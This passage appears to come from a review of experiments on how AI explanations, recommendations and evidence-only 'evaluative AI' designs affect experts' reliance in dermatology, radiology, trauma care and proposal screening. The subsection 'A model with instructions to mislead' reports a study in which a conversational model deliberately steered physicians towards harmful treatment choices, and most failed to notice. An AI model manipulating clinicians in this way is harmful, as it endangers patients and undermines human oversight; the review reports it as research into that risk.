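### Which reasons justify designing for the preference

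These studies can't establish how much each reason contributes. Their samples were small (32 pilots, 25 physicians and six care teams, 16 HIV staff, 14 critical-care clinicians and five psychologists), and much of the evidence is self-reported. Experts may also say the same thing in an interview whether they want to use their own knowledge or to be agreed with. Their reactions when the AI disagrees should distinguish these motives, because an expert who wants help with reasoning should still value a display that shows a serious problem with their plan, while one who wants agreement should like it less.

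Only some of these reasons justify giving experts what they prefer. When experts have information the system lacks, making room for it is justified because it can lead to better decisions. When they already know the obvious reasons for a recommendation, leaving those reasons out saves time. Experts' responsibility justifies letting them question and check the advice. Their control is worth protecting when they use it to add what they know, or when they would otherwise abandon a useful tool.

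Overconfidence and the comfort of agreement are reasons not to fully accommodate experts' preference for starting from their own judgement. A system could still start from the expert's hypothesis, but it should make the evidence against that hypothesis hard to miss. An explanation that only confirmed the hypothesis would please these experts but leave their mistakes uncorrected. Experts' concern for status doesn't justify a design on its own, but if a hospital ignores it, its senior doctors may not use the system.

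Three of the pilots asked why the system had recommended a particular airport, but 17 asked exactly what it took into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach. A short list of what the AI has not considered would be easy to add, and these questions suggest it would help experts see where their own knowledge is needed.

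## What explanations do to experts' reliance

Domain experts can compare an AI's explanation with what they already know, so they ought to be better than lay people at telling good advice from bad. Experiments with doctors and other experts suggest that this comparison helps in some situations and hardly at all in others.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that directly assessed how explanations affected clinicians' decisions. Twenty-three reported a positive effect and only one a negative effect. But only six studies assessed safety, and two of those found a positive effect and two a negative one. Even when explanations improve decisions on average, experts may correct fewer of the AI's mistakes, so the most informative experiments report results separately for right and wrong advice.

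### Lay people and doctors diagnosing skin diseases

The dermatology study that Columbia DBMI describes is one of the largest of these. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students for *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026 under a different title.

Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin with one of four displays. The simplest showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others added a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a rationale by GPT-4V, a version of the language model GPT-4 that can process images. All three were persuasive explanations, since they backed the AI's prediction.

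The lay people only had to say whether a mole was a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or harmless. They were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with the AI, which classified ten of the 12 moles correctly. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
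| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Rationales had the largest effect in both directions, and they hurt significantly more than the bare prediction when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI's account of the journal version rounds the same two figures for rationales to 13% and 21%. Rationales still came out ahead overall because the AI made few mistakes. At these rates, they would beat the bare prediction with any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time.

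GPT-4V rarely described features that weren't in the photograph. In one case, the AI misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma, with the rationale "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A lay person could look at the photograph and agree, without knowing that some harmless moles are lopsided too. The lay people also paid little attention to how good a rationale was. When the AI was right, low-quality rationales raised their accuracy about 12 points more than low-quality heat maps did.

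The physicians had the much harder task of naming up to three possible diseases from a photograph, with no patient history. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and rationales raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. These figures come from the preprint. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports the same order for the journal version, with clinicians doing best when they saw only the prediction.

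Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the physicians' expertise protected them. In Zewe's article, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the physicians would have got few answers right without the AI. Each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or roughly 380 across the group. If they would have got 11.5% of those cases right on their own, wrong advice could have spoiled only about 44 answers, or 11 per display. A physician who swapped one wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have affected the result. The lay people started with about 70% right, so wrong advice could have spoiled a much larger share of their answers.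 Comparing the two groups therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to expertise.

The physicians were also cautious about good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, far below the AI's own 79%. Their three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time, so they often seem to have listed the AI's answer below one of their own. People who treat most advice this way will also resist bad advice, even if they can't recognise it.

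The medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues found that the students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They also counted "deferential" participants, who gave right answers only when the AI was right, and found significantly more of them among the students. But this measure partly reflects knowledge. Someone who can't recognise any of the diseases will be wrong whenever the AI is wrong, whether or not they defer to it. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate on their own. Counting how often each group adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be more informative.

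Rationales did clearly help physicians in one way, by making them better at judging when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without AI. This held even when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the other displays made physicians' confidence match their accuracy less well, and rationales had the same effect on lay people. Better calibration could be useful in a clinic even if accuracy stays the same, because a doctor who knows a diagnosis is doubtful can order a test or ask a dermatologist.

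### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when the advice appeared. Some participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. Others saw the advice along with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden.

The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for lay people or physicians, but it did seem to affect deference. When the advice came first, the share of deferential participants among lay people was 8.4 points higher on average, though this was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw rationales. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

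This result gives that advice little support, though the advice may still be good. Each of the eight combinations of display and order had about 19 of the 153 physicians, so an increase of 19 points represents three or four people. The measure of deference also has the flaw described above.

Some evidence points the other way. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. The two findings are compatible, since early advice may have more influence, which helps when the advice is right and does harm when it is wrong.

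### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

Spitzer and colleagues tested the format of explanations on 101 radiologists in the United States, who had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan, for a total of 2,020 assessments. One group had no AI. The other three had advice from GPT-4 in different formats:

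- a standard answer, which gave one diagnosis with little or no reasoning;
- a list of five possible diagnoses, from most to least likely, with a short justification for each;
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

The table compares the three formats. The last two columns show how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI when its answer and explanation were both right, and when both were wrong.

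| Format | AI's accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 5.0 | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 2.5 | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. Radiologists who saw it were 7.2 points more accurate than those with the standard answer and 9.7 points more accurate than those with the list.

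This result counts against the simple rule that showing alternatives helps experts think for themselves. Radiologists given the list accepted a wrong first answer far more often than those given the other two formats. Yet the list looks like the most supportive of the three, since it names several diagnoses and shows how well each fits the patient. The step-by-step text gave reasons for a single diagnosis, which makes it largely persuasive, but radiologists rejected most of its mistakes.

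One of the cases suggests why. A woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and signs of cancer in her liver and spine. The right diagnosis was a melanoma that had begun in the eye, and the step-by-step reasoning reached it. The list put metastatic carcinoma first, left out melanoma, and explained in a sentence or two why each of the other four diseases was less likely. Those alternatives gave no reason to doubt the first answer, and dismissing them may have made it look more secure.

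Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete to doctors even when it isn't, so they stop looking for a sixth. Of the 20 cases, the list omitted the correct diagnosis in four and included it below first place in three. A more supportive design would cover the diagnosis the radiologist had in mind and include evidence against the AI's top diagnosis as well as against the alternatives.

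The formats in the experiment also differed in how good the advice was, so the results don't show that step-by-step reasoning is the better format in general. GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis in 16 cases when asked to reason in steps, compared with 13 when it wrote a list. It also made mistakes in different cases depending on the format, and those in the list may have been harder to spot.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of format from that of quality in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right. But its advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list, compared with 77.6% without AI. The AI probably got most of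 these cases right, so they are weak evidence of how well each format helps doctors catch errors. To settle the question, a study would have to present the same diagnoses, including the same mistakes, in each format.

Radiologists did significantly better with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, even when the analysis included only cases from their own subspecialties. They rated the three formats about equally helpful, so asking which they liked would not have revealed any problem with the list.

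### Judging proposals instead of patients

Many experts make decisions that have no clear right answer. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied people who screened 48 real proposals for a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social projects. Screeners decided whether each proposal was good enough for the next round. They worked without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a rationale.

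*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the 228 participants as experienced evaluators, but Lane and colleagues count only 72 of them as experts. These were employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve, who didn't necessarily know much about health. The other 156 were screeners from the wider community.

Screeners who used AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it. Adding a rationale made no difference when the AI rejected a proposal on objective grounds, meaning facts a screener could verify. When the AI rejected one on subjective grounds, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often with a rationale than without. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

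This fits the idea that people are safer when they can check an explanation. Screeners can look for a missing fact in the proposal, but they can't easily disprove a confident opinion about its merits. The researchers also recorded mouse clicks. When the AI rejected a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were given a rationale. Looking more closely may have led them to overrule it, but they may also have looked more closely because they already disagreed.

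Following the AI more often did not lead to better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the same experiment, reports that people screened better with either kind of AI advice than alone, but that adding rationales to the recommendations brought no further improvement. Wright quotes a still later version, in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The versions disagree about whether advice with a rationale is better than no AI, but neither finds that adding a rationale improves on the recommendation alone.

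According to Wright, rationales also led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent panel of experts thought should advance. The panel's verdict on subjective criteria is an opinion, so some of these rejections may have been reasonable. But when screeners wrongly reject an unusual idea, usually nobody gets a chance to correct the mistake.

The researchers attribute this to screeners reading the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal. Rollwagen and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about the hospital planners, but in their study less confident planners accepted more suggestions with or without explanations, and seeing explanations was not related to acceptance.

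### Sources that seem to support the answer

Giving experts the sources behind an answer is one way to let them check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after specialist training.

Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw the AI's answer with passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then revise their own.

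The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. Together, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they disagreed with the AI, their response depended heavily on how they assessed the passages.

| Physician's view of the passages | Adopted the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong |
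|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians' checks of the AI were useful on average. The AI's answer was right for 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support, and for 65.8% of the others. But no passage could really have supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that some passages were about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to answer the question. A physician who recognised the topic could easily mistake such a passage for support.

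The drop from 92.0% to 34.8% is large but based on only 48 decisions, and the true figure for apparently supported answers could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already inclined to switch may have rated them more generously. An experiment would have to vary the passages at random to show that they caused the switching. The researchers cite a study in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in AI answers, though those people weren't experts.

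The paper's figures show that under-reliance was a more common mistake than the false reliance emphasised in its title. Physicians failed 61 times to adopt a right answer from the AI, and 17 times gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. Even in the table's 75 disagreements where physicians saw no support in the passages, the AI was right 50 times, and they adopted its answer in only 17 of those 50. The AI was right in about 87.5% of all decisions, so the physicians would have done better by always following it.

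### A model with instructions to mislead

In all these experiments, the AI's mistakes were accidental. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested what happens when a model deliberately guides doctors towards a bad decision. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain and nerve conditions.

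The physicians made diagnosis and treatment decisions in anonymised cases with help from a conversational AI. Each used the same model under two conditions without knowing it. The model had instructions to steer them towards options that a consensus of experts considered harmful in one condition, and towards the correct options in the other.

| | Model steering towards correct options | Model steering towards harmful options |
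|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians from the misleading model. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with it, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model. Only two physicians reported suspecting that it was systematically steering or manipulating them.

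The 47-point difference is between good and bad guidance. The experiment had no condition without AI, so it can't show how many harmful decisions the physicians would have made alone. Still, specialists would be unlikely to choose harmful options half the time in their own field without bad guidance.

The 49% also doesn't estimate how often doctors accept ordinary AI errors. These aren't designed to cause harm, and some look absurd to a specialist, while a model set up to mislead can avoid errors that obvious. The result matters most for the idea that AI advice is safe when a human has the final say, because a hospital whose AI system had been tampered with couldn't count on its doctors to notice.

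### What expertise protects against

Expertise helps most when the expert knows something that contradicts the AI's answer. In the dermatology questions, when the AI was wrong, physicians who saw no support for its answer in the passages almost always kept their own correct answer. The radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. Experience also gave partial protection against the AI's errors in the mammogram experiment.

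Expertise helps much less when the individual statements in an explanation are true. An expert can confirm that a passage is about the right disease and still miss that the conclusion doesn't follow, much as largely accurate texts misled doctors in the chest X-ray study. Expertise may even make such texts more convincing, because an expert recognises more of the statements as correct, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

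Explanations can also mislead experts by what they leave out. The radiologists who saw a list without melanoma had the training to think of it, but the five plausible diseases on the list gave them little reason to look further.

On subjective questions, experts did not appear to be harder to sway than non-experts, but the evidence is limited. The experts in the MIT Solve experiment had links to the organisation but not necessarily any special skill in judging health projects. A venture capitalist with a long record of successful investments might be harder to sway.

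The physicians in the skin-disease study were experts in medicine, but most could not identify these diseases from a photograph. Their resistance to wrong advice probably came more from general caution than from knowledge of skin disease. Such caution lowers accuracy when the AI is good, as their low final accuracy shows. The neurocritical care specialists were working in their own field but were much easier to mislead, perhaps because they were talking to a model that could respond to them instead of reading a fixed text.

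Lane and colleagues suggest that people skilled at working with AI scrutinise its recommendations more, and that this skill is distinct from knowledge of the field. However, training people in this skill may not be enough to protect them from bad advice. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' accuracy even though the doctors had been taught about AI.

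### Older models, newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are now well behind the best. GPT-4V wrote the rationales for the skin photographs, and GPT-4 advised the radiologists and the MIT Solve screeners. Llama 4 Scout produced the dermatology answers with sources. Chanda and colleagues chose it because a hospital could run it on its own computers.

They also compared Llama 4 with a stronger model, GPT-5, on open-ended questions from recent case reports. Without access to sources, Llama 4 answered 51.3% correctly and GPT-5 answered 77.1%. Access to sources narrowed the gap, to 62.2% and 80.5%. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.

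Rejecting an AI's advice lowers physicians' accuracy more when the AI is more accurate. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the physicians'. Suppose also that the physicians are as accurate on their own, and as willing to change their minds, as those in the dermatology study. They would then be right about 87% of the time, eight points below the AI. Of the 13% of cases they got wrong, about ten points would come from rejecting the AI's right answers and only about one from abandoning their own right answers. The rest would be cases that both got wrong.

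But better models may also make mistakes that are harder to catch, as Zhu and colleagues' work suggested. In the same example, if the physicians never resisted a wrong answer, their accuracy would fall only to about 85%. Rejecting good advice would still reduce accuracy more on average. But the average treats all errors as equally serious, and a hospital may reasonably worry more about a doctor who was talked out of the right treatment than about one who rejected good advice. The example also assumes that the AI is trying to be right.

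## Systems that give evidence instead of a recommendation

Evaluative AI, which Miller proposed in 2023, gives no recommendation, so a wrong one can't mislead the expert. The user names a hypothesis, the system returns the evidence for and against it, and the user decides. In the first tests, people given only evidence made fewer of the AI's mistakes, but they also missed some answers the AI got right, and the evidence sometimes misled them.

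### What the design is meant to cure

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. Of seven possible diagnoses, it filters out four as unlikely and highlights the other three. When the doctor selects one of them, basal cell carcinoma, the tool shows the evidence for and against it. The lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then look at the evidence on melanoma, or compare any two diagnoses, regardless of which one the AI rates most likely.

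Each part of this design addresses a criticism of recommendations. A single recommended answer encourages people to fixate on it, so the tool highlights several possible answers. People follow wrong recommendations, so the tool doesn't make any. A doctor who disagrees with a recommendation gets little help from the system, so the tool offers evidence about the doctor's own idea. The doctor also stays in control by choosing what to examine.

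The least certain benefit of these systems is that they would reduce under-reliance. Miller admits that people who ignore an AI's recommendations and explanations may ignore its evidence too. In one study he describes, many expert board-game players paid little attention to an AI assistant's advice, and adding explanations didn't help. He hopes people will engage more with a tool that follows their own way of reasoning.

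People seem to like the idea. Miller once asked the audience of a talk to choose between two imaginary friends, Bluster, who gives answers and defends them, and Prudence, who gives feedback on your own plans. Only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. The vote compared persuasion and support almost directly, but it is weak evidence about what domain experts want. The description of Bluster as someone who gives an opinion even when unsure is unflattering, and nobody in the audience had to do the extra work that Prudence requires.

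### Measuring the weight of evidence

To show evidence for and against a diagnosis, a system needs a measure of how strongly each finding counts. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used one called the weight of evidence, which builds on work by the statistician I. J. Good:

weight of evidence = log [ P(finding | hypothesis) / P(finding | not hypothesis) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is its probability if the hypothesis is false. If a finding is more common in patients with a disease than in those without it, the weight is positive and the finding supports that diagnosis. If it is less common, the weight is negative. A weight of zero means the finding is not evidence either way.

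The logarithm makes the weights easy to combine. By Bayes' rule, adding the weights to the logarithm of the prior odds gives the logarithm of the new odds. Multiplying the prior odds by the fractions themselves gives the same new odds.

Suppose the odds that a patient has a certain disease are 1 to 4 before any tests, a probability of 20%. The patient has one finding that occurs in 60% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it, and another that occurs in 30% of people with the disease and 50% of people without it.

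| | Fraction | Weight (natural log) | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the findings | | | 0.25 | 20% |
| After the first finding | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | +1.10 | 0.75 | 43% |
| After the second finding | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.45 | 31% |

The calculation is 0.25 × 3 × 0.6 = 0.45, and odds of 0.45 to 1 are a probability of 31%.

A doctor who saw only the two weights could easily draw the wrong conclusion. They add up to +0.59, which favours the disease, but the patient probably doesn't have it because it was unlikely to begin with. Le and colleagues note that choosing the hypothesis with the highest total weight works only if all the hypotheses were equally likely at the start. They could arrange this in their data by including equal numbers of cases of each kind. A hospital can't choose its patients that way, so its system would also have to show the prior odds.

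The right decision also depends on how good or bad each outcome would be, not just on the probability. If the disease is a blood clot in the lung, a 31% probability is ample reason to order a scan. Miller lists judging outcomes this way as part of good decision support, and acknowledges that evaluative AI does not help with it.

The method also assumes that the findings are independent given the hypothesis and given its negation. Among patients with the disease, one finding must not make the other more or less likely, and the same must be true among patients without it. If two findings always occur together, the second adds no information. Suppose both have a fraction of 3. The correct odds are then 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 43%, but a system that treats the findings as independent calculates 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25, or 69%.

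The second half of the assumption is hard to meet when several diagnoses are possible. For example, some patients without pneumonia may have a clot and others heart failure. If sharp chest pain and recent surgery are both common with clots and rare with heart failure, they will tend to occur together among patients without pneumonia, even if they are unrelated within each disease.

Users can correct some of these problems themselves. Le and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by a number that reflects how important the user considers that finding. Their example is a skin image in which dense hair has a high weight. A clinician who knows that hair is irrelevant can in effect multiply its weight by zero.

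For images, the system first has to extract findings from the picture. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this for the same seven skin diagnoses. In one version, the findings have names such as "irregular streaks", which the model learned from a separate set of labelled images. In the other, the model finds its own visual features and labels them only with numbers, so the doctor has to work out what "Feature 3" is from the marked area and five other images that share it.

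The tool's models were about as accurate as the ordinary image classifiers they were based on. For one classifier, the version with numbered features scored 80.6 on a common accuracy measure, and the original scored 80.3. But the researchers did not test the tool on doctors, so it is unknown whether doctors can use this kind of evidence.

### House prices and hidden recommendations

Le and colleagues tested the weight of evidence on 302 members of the public, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's recommendation and the weights for that answer. A second group saw the same weights but not the answer they referred to. The third, "hypothesis-driven" group saw the weights for all three price levels and no recommendation.

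Two of the groups never saw the AI's answer, so their over-reliance and under-reliance figures in the table measure only how often they happened to agree with it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between people's confidence in their answer and whether it was right (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Someone who is 70% sure scores 0.09 if right and 0.49 if wrong, so lower scores are better.

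| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence with the answer hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The hypothesis-driven group had the best Brier score, by a small but statistically significant margin, and took no longer than the others. It also copied far fewer of the AI's mistakes than the group that was given recommendations.

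The middle column helps explain why. Hiding the recommendation alone cut over-reliance by about 20 points, and showing evidence on every price did not lower it further. The fuller evidence did reduce under-reliance, from 41.3% to 24.4%. So in this experiment, two-sided evidence seems to have been useful mainly for restoring good advice that people lost when the recommendation was hidden. The comparison isn't perfect, because the group with only the recommendation hidden had to guess which price the evidence was about, and many seem to have given up on it.

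The experiment also favoured ignoring the AI, which was wrong about six of the 12 houses. With a more accurate AI, missing its good advice would matter more. If everyone who avoided a wrong AI answer found the right one, then at the rates in the table, recommendations would lead to higher accuracy than hypothesis-driven support whenever the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. If some of these people in each group chose another wrong price instead, this threshold would be lower.

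Another 95 people did the same task and explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence on all three prices mentioned using it more often than the other groups did for 10 of the 12 houses. Some also noticed when the AI's evidence didn't clearly favour one price. One wrote that the low and medium prices had equal evidence on both sides, and chose medium because its evidence was more balanced.

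For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the price was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. It persuaded people as completely as a recommendation could have, although the system made none.

### A test that found no benefit

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reported less encouraging results. In Germany, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. They had 20 facts about each stranger, including age, education and life satisfaction, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The strangers came from a pool of 20 people, and the AI, a simple statistical model, correctly classified 15 of them. Participants saw evidence based on SHAP values, both as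 bar charts and as text.

| Support | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence shown automatically | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence shown on request ("evaluative AI") | 0.230 | 51.7 |

Kornowicz had predicted that the evaluative AI group would make the best estimates, but it had the worst average score, not much better than the 0.25 that a person would get by always answering 50%. The differences in score between the five groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI made people's estimates worse. All three groups with evidence were significantly slower than the group with no help and the group with only a recommendation.

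Many participants made limited use of the evidence. Only 57 of the 91 people who had to click to see it opened both sides for every stranger. When people in this group later described how they had decided, they mentioned 1.6 facts about the strangers on average, compared with 3.1 among those who had no AI. Kornowicz suggests that people may have relied on the AI for some of their thinking, even though it gave no recommendation. But they may have mentioned fewer facts because they used the space to write about the AI.

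This test covered only part of Miller's proposal. Participants didn't name hypotheses, and there were only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. A doctor with seven possible diagnoses might use the evidence to discover one they had overlooked, which could not happen here.

The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. The house-price AI was right half the time, and the income AI about three quarters of the time. At the rates Le and colleagues measured, recommendations and hypothesis-driven support would lead to almost equally accurate decisions if the AI were right three quarters of the time. The tasks were too different for this to be more than a possible explanation.

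### Trauma doctors with and without a recommendation

Lay people judging strangers' incomes differ greatly from the experts Miller had in mind. The earlier flight-simulator and sepsis experiments tested related designs on experts, but neither could establish that evidence alone improved their decisions. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison in a study of 35 clinicians trained to treat severe injuries.

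Each clinician heard spoken reports on 12 injured children, based on real cases. Within 30 seconds of the end of each report, they had to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. For three children, they had no AI. For another three, a display listed the findings as they came up in the report and marked the abnormal ones. For the remaining six, the display also gave a risk level and a recommendation on each treatment when the report ended. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

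The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI, a statistically significant improvement. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which could easily be due to chance. But the difference between the two kinds of support was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that adding recommendations improved decisions.

Other results make it doubtful that the recommendations caused the higher accuracy. Clinicians were not detectably more accurate when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong. Many had also chosen their final answer before the recommendation appeared, and 64% of those answers were correct, compared with 55% of the answers clinicians chose during the report when they had information alone. The two displays worked in the same way until the recommendation appeared. The 64% is slightly inflated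 because it excludes early answers that clinicians later corrected, but only 16 of the 408 decisions changed from wrong to right after a recommendation appeared. Chance or easier cases probably account for part of the advantage.

The information display was only partly evaluative AI, because it didn't sort the findings into those for and against each treatment. Mastrianni and colleagues had included such a layout among the mock-ups they showed to nine emergency physicians, but six said they preferred mock-ups that highlighted abnormal findings and changes over time. Doctors under time pressure may want to know what is wrong with the patient more than whether each finding counts for or against a treatment.

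These doctors didn't reject recommendations either. In an earlier survey at one hospital, 17 of 19 physicians said that such a system should recommend treatments. One interviewee said that a label of "medium risk" would leave them asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?" In the experiment, information with recommendations was the most popular option overall, though only 18 clinicians took the recommendations into account and 12 ignored them. One emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful "even if AI is 'wrong'", because it forced them to stop and think, but a surgeon found the same experience "discomfiting".

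Sporsem and colleagues spent 18 months following a team at a Norwegian hospital that was developing an AI to predict cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of babies. Experienced clinicians make this judgement partly by instinct, and one described it as a "gut feeling". The team first tried standard methods for explaining how the AI worked, but these did not satisfy the clinicians. A simple graph won their trust by letting them examine the AI's prediction and compare it with their own assessment.

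The clinicians therefore only needed to be able to check the AI's answer, and it didn't have to be hidden from them. This was a case study with three clinicians and nine babies. It shows what made the clinicians trust the system, but not whether the system would have improved their decisions, because they saw each prediction only after deciding on the baby's further care.

### Predicting the user's mistake

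Evaluative AI relies on users to say what they are thinking. In the contrastive explanations that Buçinca and colleagues tested, the AI instead predicts the user's answer and explains why its own is better. These explanations still include a recommendation, but they address the user's reasoning more directly than ordinary explanations do.

The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, who is 62, not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system scores each exercise on how well it fits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. It has two sets of weights, one based on the choices of an expert in exercise science and the other on the choices of lay people who did the task without AI.

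The system uses the expert's weights to choose its recommendation, which for Natalie is pilates. It uses the lay people's weights to predict the user's likely mistake, which is the highest-scoring exercise other than the recommended one. For Natalie, this is resistance training. The system then compares the two exercises using the expert's weights and keeps only the factors on which they differ. A language model turns these factors into text, which tells the user that many people would choose resistance training but that pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation would list everything in favour of pilates, including that it is low intensity and that Natalie could do it indoors, neither of which helps explain why resistance training is worse.

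The 628 participants were members of the public. They each did five tasks alone, then 14 with one kind of support, then five more alone. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 71.4%.

| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 30% | 32% |
| Recommendation and reasons for it | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with the answer the user had just given | 57% | 43% |

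The last column shows the gain in unaided skill mentioned earlier. A hospital that wants its junior doctors to improve might therefore prefer contrasts with a predicted mistake, even if the contrasts don't improve decisions today.

It is less clear that predicting the mistake helped. Another group saw the AI's answer contrasted with a randomly chosen exercise, and scored 41% afterwards. The six-point gap between this group and the one shown predicted mistakes was only marginally significant (p = .09). When users answered first, the system had their actual answer and did not need to predict it, but its explanations did not produce significantly more learning than the ordinary ones. Some of the benefit may come from having two options to compare.

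The contrast did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 58% of the time, whether they saw the predicted mistake or the ordinary explanation. Participants with AI support got 14% of these tasks right, about half the rate of people with no AI. The experiment made these errors especially hard to catch, because whenever the AI's answer was wrong, so was the alternative in the explanation.

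An expert's mistakes would probably be harder to predict than a lay person's. Even the lay people's choices varied so much that Buçinca and colleagues recommend building a separate model of each user. Experts make fewer mistakes for a model to learn from, and their mistakes may depend on details of the case. The researchers suggest that in medicine, the explanation could instead contrast the AI's choice with the treatment that guidelines recommend. A doctor would then learn why the AI had departed from the guidelines, for instance because of a drug the patient was already taking.

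### Time, effort and lost advice

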